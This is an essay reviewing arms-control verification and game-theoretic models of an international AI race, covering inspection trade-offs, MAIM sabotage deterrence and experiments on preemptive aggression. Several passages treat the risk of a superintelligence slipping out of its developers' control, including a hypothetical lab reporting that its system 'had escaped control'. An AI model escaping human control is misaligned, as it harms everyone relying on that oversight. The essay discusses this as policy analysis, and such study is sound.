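A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state is greedy or has something illegal to hide. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that a severe enough trade-off for either state rules out a deal. But if inspectors learned nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, even on a weapon that could decide a war.

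### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three settings, chosen because they differed widely in period, weapons and type of state. In each, they looked at how officials judged both their ability to detect cheating and the risks of inspection.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes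 also handled Saddam's personal security, so investigating it would have shown how he protected himself. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved this office or his palaces.

Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Saddam had good reason to be suspicious of the inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the two sides would have reached a deal and avoided the 2003 war. That conclusion is less certain, because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have stopped even if inspectors had reported that he had no hidden weapons.

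Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscripts could return to service and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. Inspections could have helped, and both Britain and France thought they had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want inspectors at home, where they would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would then lose confidence in the British guarantee against a German attack. The United States worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

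Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the records that Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons determined which arms the powers limited. The powers discussed the distinction, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

The CIA described this trade-off in a 1951 estimate, writing that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal its forces but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and objected that a freeze would leave it with fewer weapons than the United States. American officials privately decided that inspections of some production facilities would not be in their own interest either. The 1972 SALT I agreement avoided the problem by limiting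 missile launchers, which satellites could count.

A proposal for inspections could also be insincere. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and so give up the moral high ground. Soviet officials who suspected propaganda were sometimes right, even though the inspections would have made cheating harder.

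The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, whose mobile launchers could evade detection by satellite. The United States had first called for inspections anywhere and at any time, but its own agencies became alarmed at the idea of Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants. The treaty allowed narrower access. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages, so American engineers developed a sensor for the plant's exit that could measure a missile's second stage without opening its canister. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile without learning the technical details of a permitted one.

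The Soviet leadership had also reconsidered what it needed to hide. In 1986 the head of the general staff warned the Politburo that inspections would expose the weakness and disorganization of Soviet divisions in Europe. Political leaders overruled him because they had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military but do little to change the balance of power.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. We can't tell from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since a state may also refuse an agreement because it expects to win the race or because the proposed limits favour its rival.

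### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, but some are much easier to control than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, A needs more access to B's facilities to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely a state uses the technology in its armed forces and civilian economy. When it is high, inspectors who look at one use can learn about many others, so the same access reveals more of B's secrets.

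| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible if states limit what inspectors see: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 |

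Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only arms control agreement to emerge there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Space technology shows how a technology can move into this zone. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept strategic weapons out of orbit without verification provisions. By the late 1970s, the armed forces and the civilian economy both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet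 side to check. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were also hard to tell apart, but the technology was much less integrated. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency needed close access to civilian sites. But its inspectors would learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or conventional bases. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear programme, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

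The classification involves judgement, and it is hard to separate the nature of a technology from everything else that affects negotiations. For example, Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that the rockets themselves had changed, since by the late 1960s military missiles were going into silos while civilian space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. Both changes probably helped.

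### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI inspections could endanger the inspected state. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Because the armed forces and the economy will use AI for so many purposes, that access could reveal weaknesses in systems the agreement doesn't cover. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies some similarities between the two fields, including the need to count dual-use items across a whole country while protecting sensitive information. An important difference is how widely AI will be integrated into other systems. A nuclear inspector can visit an enrichment plant without learning much about the rest of the army, but an AI inspector may not be able to examine one system without learning about others.

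*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this conclusion for AI in general but makes an exception for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such projects would need the largest data centres, which would distinguish them from most civilian AI. Superintelligence also could not be integrated into the economy before it was built. Governments could reduce the risk further by training it on separate computers from those that run military AI. The argument would weaken if developers learned to train it across many sites or with much less computing power.

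This exception seems only partly convincing. A very large data centre is easy to see, but inspectors might still have to examine the work done there to learn its purpose. The company developing the future system may also use similar code, chips and staff for products that the armed forces already buy, so its laboratory would be integrated even though the system would not yet be.

Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out several features of AI that affect the chances of a deal, including speed. They assume that a single period of secret work has only a small chance of success, so A can usually react in time. If λ in the earlier example were 0.5 instead of 0.1, B's temptation to cheat would rise to 1.75, while the deterrent would be only 0.9 even if detection were certain. This may be a serious problem for AI if a state can quickly turn a civilian model to military use.

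In the formal model, what inspectors learn helps their government only if the deal breaks down. AI inspections could also help it while both sides are still complying. Inspectors can't carry a missile away from a base, but those with deep access to an AI laboratory might copy an AI model or learn how to build one, which would make their own state more capable.

In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. False alarms seem likely for AI because permitted civilian work can look much like forbidden work.

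Shared danger has the opposite effect. B's new weapons threaten only A in the model, whereas an uncontrolled AI system could also harm the state that built it, so avoiding that danger would make a deal more valuable. If this raised *S* from 1 to 2 and left the other numbers unchanged, a detection probability of 0.1 would give a deterrent of 0.342, enough to prevent cheating without any inspectors. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets in return for a treaty on superintelligence. But the danger has this effect only if both governments believe in it. In 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* expected states to accept a lighter burden of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a fairly low priority. It added that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

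For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. Two governments could ban certain AI-enabled attacks, for example, and watch for their effects without inspecting each other's laboratories. However, a state could then respond only after the damage is done, which might be acceptable for a small cyberattack but not for an accident from which nobody could recover.

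If inspections are necessary, a third party could carry them out and report only whether each state is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to expose cheating and keep everything else secret, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, warn against domestic pressure for more transparency than an agreement needs. A government that demands full access to its rival's AI laboratories may prevent a deal that needed only a narrower check.

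## Formal models of an AI race: when information or safety knowledge raises the risk

In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness is dangerous because it gives a rival information it can use in a conflict. In models of technology races, openness can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. Two developers who discover that they are almost level may both cut corners on safety to finish first, which can lead to an accident that harms everyone.

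### What rivals know about each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

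A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it does not care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, and both teams know the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can overtake it by dropping its safety level just below 0.2. The laggard would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A wider lead would let it choose a higher safety level.

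Things go differently if each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then choose more safety and weak teams gamble, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams do not even know their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) and maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
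|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government can't choose to forget what it knows about its own laboratories, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. When *µ* is 2, skill counts for more than risk-taking, and publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. In the bottom row, publication makes the race safer. Without it, even the most capable team takes risks, but with it and moderate enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take no risks.

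Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and so with reaching agreements that might stop the race. Their calculations don't include this effect.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds a measure of *decisiveness*, *m*. If a state's score exceeds its rival's by *x*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*mx*)), where e is about 2.718. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning only from 50 to about 52 per cent. When *m* is 6, the same lead raises it to 65 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 raises it to 95 per cent.

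The effect of openness depends on this number. In an example with high enmity (0.9) and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above 6. Two states that know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners if a tiny lead decides the race. As luck becomes more important, they become more careful more quickly than states that can see only their own position.

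Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was behind in a close race. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, made the American satellite project urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. In the missile race, the harm came from secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

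They suggest that credible disclosure by Moscow might have prevented the missile race. The later history does not fit this very well, because the American force still grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after Washington had learned that Moscow was far behind.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they put speed first. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early and most dangerous near the end, when a nervous rival would most want it.

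### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes conditions in which safety knowledge increases the danger, so sharing it may not be harmless. In the paper's model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

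In the paper's example, enmity is low (0.3) and one state is ahead. Each deployment of the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk, both states hold back and deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up before the leader has mastered the technology. Working through the example gives about a 4 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster.

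If safety research cuts the 22 per cent risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if research cut the risk of each deployment to 5 per cent, the lowest figure the example allows, the overall risk would be slightly over 5 per cent. Each deployment is safer, but the lower risk leads both states to stop waiting, an effect known as *risk compensation*.

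The result reverses if the states are already deploying the most powerful version they have. They can't become any less cautious, so every improvement reduces the risk. Bitter rivals are less inclined to wait, so a safety discovery is more likely to help between them than between states on moderately good terms. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small improvements until they amount to a large one. Researchers could also concentrate on making a weaker version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it.

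These conclusions apply to improvements that both states receive and that make a powerful system safe enough to use. They apply less clearly to knowledge that would make states more cautious, such as evidence that a widely trusted safeguard does not work.

In this model, helping a laggard catch up can either raise or lower the risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the race is safest while the gap is wide. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it barely understands, and the danger falls once it catches up. This second result differs from the earlier finding that close races are the most dangerous, because in the two earlier models somebody deploys the technology immediately, whereas here a state that has caught up can hope to win later and more safely.

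*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries. Money would work less well, because the laggard would foresee that the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to continue. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

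On this evidence, the case for openness about capabilities is strongest when research is still uncertain or a laggard is too far behind to compete, and weakest when rivals are close and a small lead is decisive. But these results concern information about a rival's strength, and a government may only need to know whether its rival has stopped. Two states could confirm that neither is running a forbidden project without publishing how close each had come to finishing it.

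### Does winning endanger the winner?

The models discussed so far assume a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that two well-informed governments should prefer not to race to superintelligence. They start from the beliefs of those who advocate racing, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

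If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A project that survived would risk losing control of its AI. To overwhelm every other military, the AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country, which in the United States could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

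Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two, but their argument only works with the values given here.) With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect.

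In another of their examples, a government's decision to build superintelligence depends on its estimates of risk. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with survival would build, because building carries the smaller risk. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

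A government that also wants dominance may build even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance of losing control if it builds, and let *g* be its gain from dominance compared with mutual restraint, on a scale where losing control is a loss of 1. It builds when (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *q*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the gain from dominance must be more than a ninth of the loss from losing control. If *q* is 1 per cent, about a hundredth is enough. If both governments reason this way, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

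This is the strongest objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard control would be. A government could easily believe that winning the race would bring a great advantage and trust its own engineers to keep control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want only security, yet they quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. They use the quotation to show why China and Russia would feel threatened, but it also suggests that some of those who favour racing want more than survival. The concentration of power might not deter a leader who expected to hold that power.

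The argument also depends on a narrow lead not becoming decisive too quickly, because the threat of attack can discourage a project only if the rival would notice it in time. Katzke and Futerman think the rival would notice, because a project this large would be visible in its construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But the last few weeks of progress might not be visible from outside the data centre. If those weeks were enough to disarm a rival, a state that had held back would be defenceless. If its payoff in that case is −20 rather than 0, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 72 per cent likely to hold back too, up from about 11 per cent.

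Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad as being left behind, since it exposes both states to war and loss of control. If the payoff from a race were −19, the required chance would fall back to one in nine. Whether the race is an assurance game therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. Governments that expect a race to end in disaster will need little reassurance to stop.

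If a laboratory published convincing evidence that its own system had escaped control, governments elsewhere might therefore raise their estimate of *q* and find restraint more attractive. But a state that wanted to slow its rival would have a reason to exaggerate such evidence. Findings that the rival could reproduce on its own systems would be harder to dismiss.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

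If governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, trust will not stop them from racing, but punishment might. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on the threat of sabotage. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

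The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the reasoning behind deterrence. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers everybody if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it. This doesn't require either government to believe that the other is peaceful, because even a greedy state would hold back if it expected to lose its data centres.

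Critics doubt that this would be stable. The LessWrong essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the proposal does not lead to an equilibrium and that uncertainty about the threat increases the risk of miscalculation. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* examines the conditions for deterrence and discusses an earlier proposal for a ban that states would enforce, if necessary, by airstrikes on rogue data centres. It notes that such a ban assumes a level of AI progress that others can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Deterrence by sabotage depends on the same assumption. If the dangerous step is a new training method rather than a new building, a rival may not know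 when to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would accept a rival turning its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage would probably appear whether or not anyone recommended them, so they want measures that make those threats more stabilizing. This reasonably answers critics who simply dislike sabotage, but it does not settle whether the threats would work, since states can have a strong motive to attack and still misjudge when to do it.

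The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because secrecy has opposite effects in the two cases. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side can hide its submarines, because the other side cannot destroy them in a surprise attack. Under MAIM, each side's AI projects have to remain visible and vulnerable. A government that feared sabotage would want to disperse its computers, protect them or put them underground. A rival that expected this would have a reason to strike early.

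Openness would therefore have mixed effects. Suppose China shows American officials where its largest data centres are, how much power they use and what its engineers are training there. This could calm the United States by showing that no forbidden project is under way, but American planners would also learn what to target if they later decided to attack. Satellites can already find very large buildings, so a list of locations may reveal little. A saboteur would gain much more from knowing which cluster is running the most advanced project, how the cluster's networks connect and when the project will finish.

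A state would also have more reason to hide its progress as its project became more dangerous. It could safely disclose that its systems were years from the threshold, but disclosing that they were only a few months away would invite an attack. If it suddenly stopped disclosing, rivals could take the silence as an admission.

Secrecy has dangers of its own. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival that cannot steal a project's results has more reason to attack, because theft might have let it keep pace. Strict secrecy may also require a state to concentrate its work in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage. Inspectors who reported only whether a project had crossed an agreed limit would avoid some of these problems, but each government would still have to decide how to respond if one had.

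## Experiments on how people read a rival's moves and offers

The formal models assume that states draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do, usually by showing different groups the same move or offer with one detail changed. Most of their subjects were students or members of the public, so the results may not hold for governments.

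### The same proposal from three authors

In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross asked passers-by in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, changing only who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent of people thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. They called the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary has made it *reactive devaluation*.

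Some of the 46-point gap may have been reasonable, even though it looks like prejudice. Gorbachev would hardly have proposed a plan he thought bad for the Soviet Union, so a pedestrian who couldn't judge the details had reason to consider who proposed it. When the plan was attributed to the analysts, 20 per cent of people thought it favoured Moscow, compared with 56 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the shift makes sense for someone who believed Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose a given plan if it favoured his own side, as an American in the 1980s might well have believed.

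Fear of cheating explains less of the gap, because the Soviet Union would have had to make the cuts no matter who proposed them. Some people may have thought Gorbachev meant to evade the cuts he proposed. Otherwise, people seem to have taken his name as a sign that the terms gave the Soviet Union a hidden advantage.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describe a similar experiment in Israel (quoted in Econlib, 2015). Israeli Jews thought less of a peace plan that Israelis had written when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. A government that reacts this way could reject terms that its own negotiators would have gladly offered.

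Proposers also misjudge the other side. Kahneman and Renshon argue that people with peaceful intentions expect others to recognize those intentions, and so underestimate how much reassurance the other side needs. A government sure of its own good faith may therefore send an AI proposal with little explanation to a rival already inclined to undervalue it.

### Seeing the dispute from the rival's side

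Butterfield thought the security dilemma arose because people failed to see how frightening they looked to others, which suggests that imagining the rival's point of view should help. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, and more among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation.

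The effect of taking the rival's perspective depended on what people already believed. A person who imagines being a Chinese or American general may conclude that the general is frightened or that he is preparing to attack. The exercise makes the general's reasoning more vivid, but it doesn't show which conclusion is right.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reuses data from perspective-taking experiments in the two countries, reports that taking the rival's perspective reduces support for escalation and that nationalism consistently predicts hawkish views. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, so the published study deserves more weight. Both studies' findings on perspective-taking could still be right if it calms people on average but hardens the views of a large minority.

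Perspective-taking may work better when people are judging an agreement. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* describes a survey experiment with 6,292 people in three waves. Some were asked to imagine themselves in the position of China or India before judging cooperation with that country on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. This raised support modestly. The effect came entirely from people with weak ties to a political party and did not depend on the country or issue. AI safety resembles these issues in that both sides could gain from an agreement, but any benefit from perspective-taking might disappear once political parties had taken positions on AI.

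*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel experiments run in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. The experiments prompted people to think about one of four other things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the threat people saw. This weakens the case for trying to calm a rival's public through explanation. The result counts less against Jervis's theory, because reading about defensive weapons is not the same as watching a rival switch to them.

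A proposer can also do harm by publicly claiming a win. During the US–China trade war, another experiment involving Quek, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, tested ways for the Chinese government to present de-escalation as a win. Some of these worked on the Chinese public, but when the United States claimed a win in the same terms, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to de-escalate, even if the United States was the side backing down. An American president who announced an AI agreement as a victory might similarly make the agreement harder for Beijing to keep.

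In a monograph for the American national security community, Abbe (2026) considers perspective-taking necessary for anticipating Chinese decisions but warns that it can amplify a conflict. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto the other side, while Chinese observers tend to see an adversary. It therefore seems safer to use perspective-taking to predict how a rival will receive an offer than to rely on it to create goodwill.

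### Striking first out of fear

Unlike surveys about what people would want their government to do, laboratory games can show what people do themselves when money is at stake. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired strangers at computers and gave each person 1,500 yen. If neither pressed a button before the time ran out, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other person and made retaliation impossible.

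Participants could never earn more by pressing the button to attack than they would if both people held back, yet about half pressed it. When only one person in each pair could attack, just 1 of 26 did. Nearly all the attacks therefore seem to have come from fear that the other person would attack.

The payoffs made fear reasonable. If two people who both press are equally likely to be first, waiting pays better only when the chance that the other person will wait is above 82 per cent. This is the assurance game again, and it requires a high level of trust.

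*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked, which lowers the required trust to 67 per cent. The researchers divided the students into groups by which of two painters they preferred. Nineteen per cent attacked, and the rate was the same within groups as between them. In the comparable part of the 2013 experiment, where the stakes were higher, the rates were 29 per cent within groups and 32 per cent between them. The lower rate in 2017 fits the argument that people need less trust when they have less to lose, although other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

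Real nationalities have a history with one another that groups of art lovers lack. *War or Peace?* (2017) reports a version of the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Americans could each keep $14 if neither player attacked, while an attacker kept $12 and left the other player with nothing. The Chinese and Japanese students played for similar sums in their own currencies. The only thing participants saw about the other player was a national flag.

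Chinese students attacked Americans 12 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and attacked Japanese students 20 points more often. Japanese students showed a similar pattern, attacking Chinese students 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. American students attacked all three nationalities at almost the same rate. In every country, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them.

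The researchers then offered everyone who had attacked a second button, which cost both people the same small amount and protected the attacker just as well. More than half of the attackers in each country switched to it, whichever nationality they faced. Most of them had apparently wanted safety more than to hurt anyone. But Chinese and Japanese students were more reluctant to switch when facing each other than when facing Americans.

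In a follow-up, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about economic ties with China before playing. After the more hostile interview, they attacked Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. After the friendlier one, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that the interviews caused the difference between these gaps fell slightly short of the usual statistical standard. The hostile interview also made viewers angrier about China's rise, but it did not significantly reduce their trust in the Chinese people or government. If anger drives some of the hostility, proof of a rival's peaceful intentions may do little to remove that hostility.

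Fear explains a smaller share of attacks in some experiments. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57 per cent of people attacked when both sides could, and 32 per cent still attacked when the other person was harmless. When participants could also choose a button with an equal cost to both sides, the share who chose to harm a harmless opponent fell to 17 per cent, or about one in six, compared with one in 26 in the original experiment.

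These games also leave out the kind of greed that matters most in an arms race, because an attacker always ends up with less than mutual restraint would have paid. Anyone who attacks a harmless person is therefore acting from spite, confusion or curiosity. The games show that fear alone can produce many attacks, which supports the spiral model. They can't show how people would behave if a successful first strike paid $20 instead of $12, which is the kind of prize some people think superintelligence would offer.

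Greater strength does not necessarily make people less fearful or aggressive, either. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play against each other. Attacks were most frequent when a group faced a single person, although the researchers had expected the most attacks from people who faced a group. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in China and the United States in which participants assigned to lead a powerful state saw more threats than other participants did. It also finds that in American documents from the Cold War, a sense of American power went along with greater perceptions of threat from the Soviet Union and China. The state that leads in AI may therefore be at least as suspicious as the one that trails.

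### Earning trust over several rounds

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players had many rounds in which to learn, unlike in a single encounter. They accumulated earnings, and either could "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim lost everything earned so far, could earn only much less afterwards and could not strike back. The experiment had four versions, designed to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. Players showed no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and hostility fell considerably where they trusted each other.

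From the 1970s the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested Osgood's plan for graduated steps, which offers governments a way to build that trust when it starts out low. They mostly had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, often against an opponent who followed a script. Students became more cooperative when the opponent announced a cooperative intention, and more trusting when the opponent repeated conciliatory acts. Keeping the two sides equal in power protected the conciliatory player from exploitation. All three results fit Osgood's advice.

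But a scripted opponent does what it announces, and the students lost only points or small sums if they trusted it wrongly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people respond to a sincere opponent than of whether they can spot an insincere one. Yoder and Haynes came closer to the second question in their test of Kydd's model, where students were uncertain about the other player's motives. Cooperation depended on how much trust players had at the outset, which is less encouraging for a government that starts out deeply suspicious.

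A shift in power makes the problem harder, because a state that expects to be weaker later may fight now. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this in *Preventive Wars* with a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising power made an offer, and a declining power could accept it or fight. The rising power's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Participants fought less when the shift was small and when the rising power could bind itself to its later terms. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced fighting. For AI, this suggests that a state gaining ground should offer a limit on how it will use its strength later, as well as good terms today. The limit has to be one it can't simply drop, which is hard to arrange between governments.

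### Whether officials behave differently

The evidence that professional diplomats do better than students is weaker than many scholars assume. In a 2022 article, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. Many differences in their attitudes come from characteristics of the elites such as social background, rather than from expertise in foreign policy. Results from students and the public are therefore a more useful guide, although no experiment puts a country's survival at stake.

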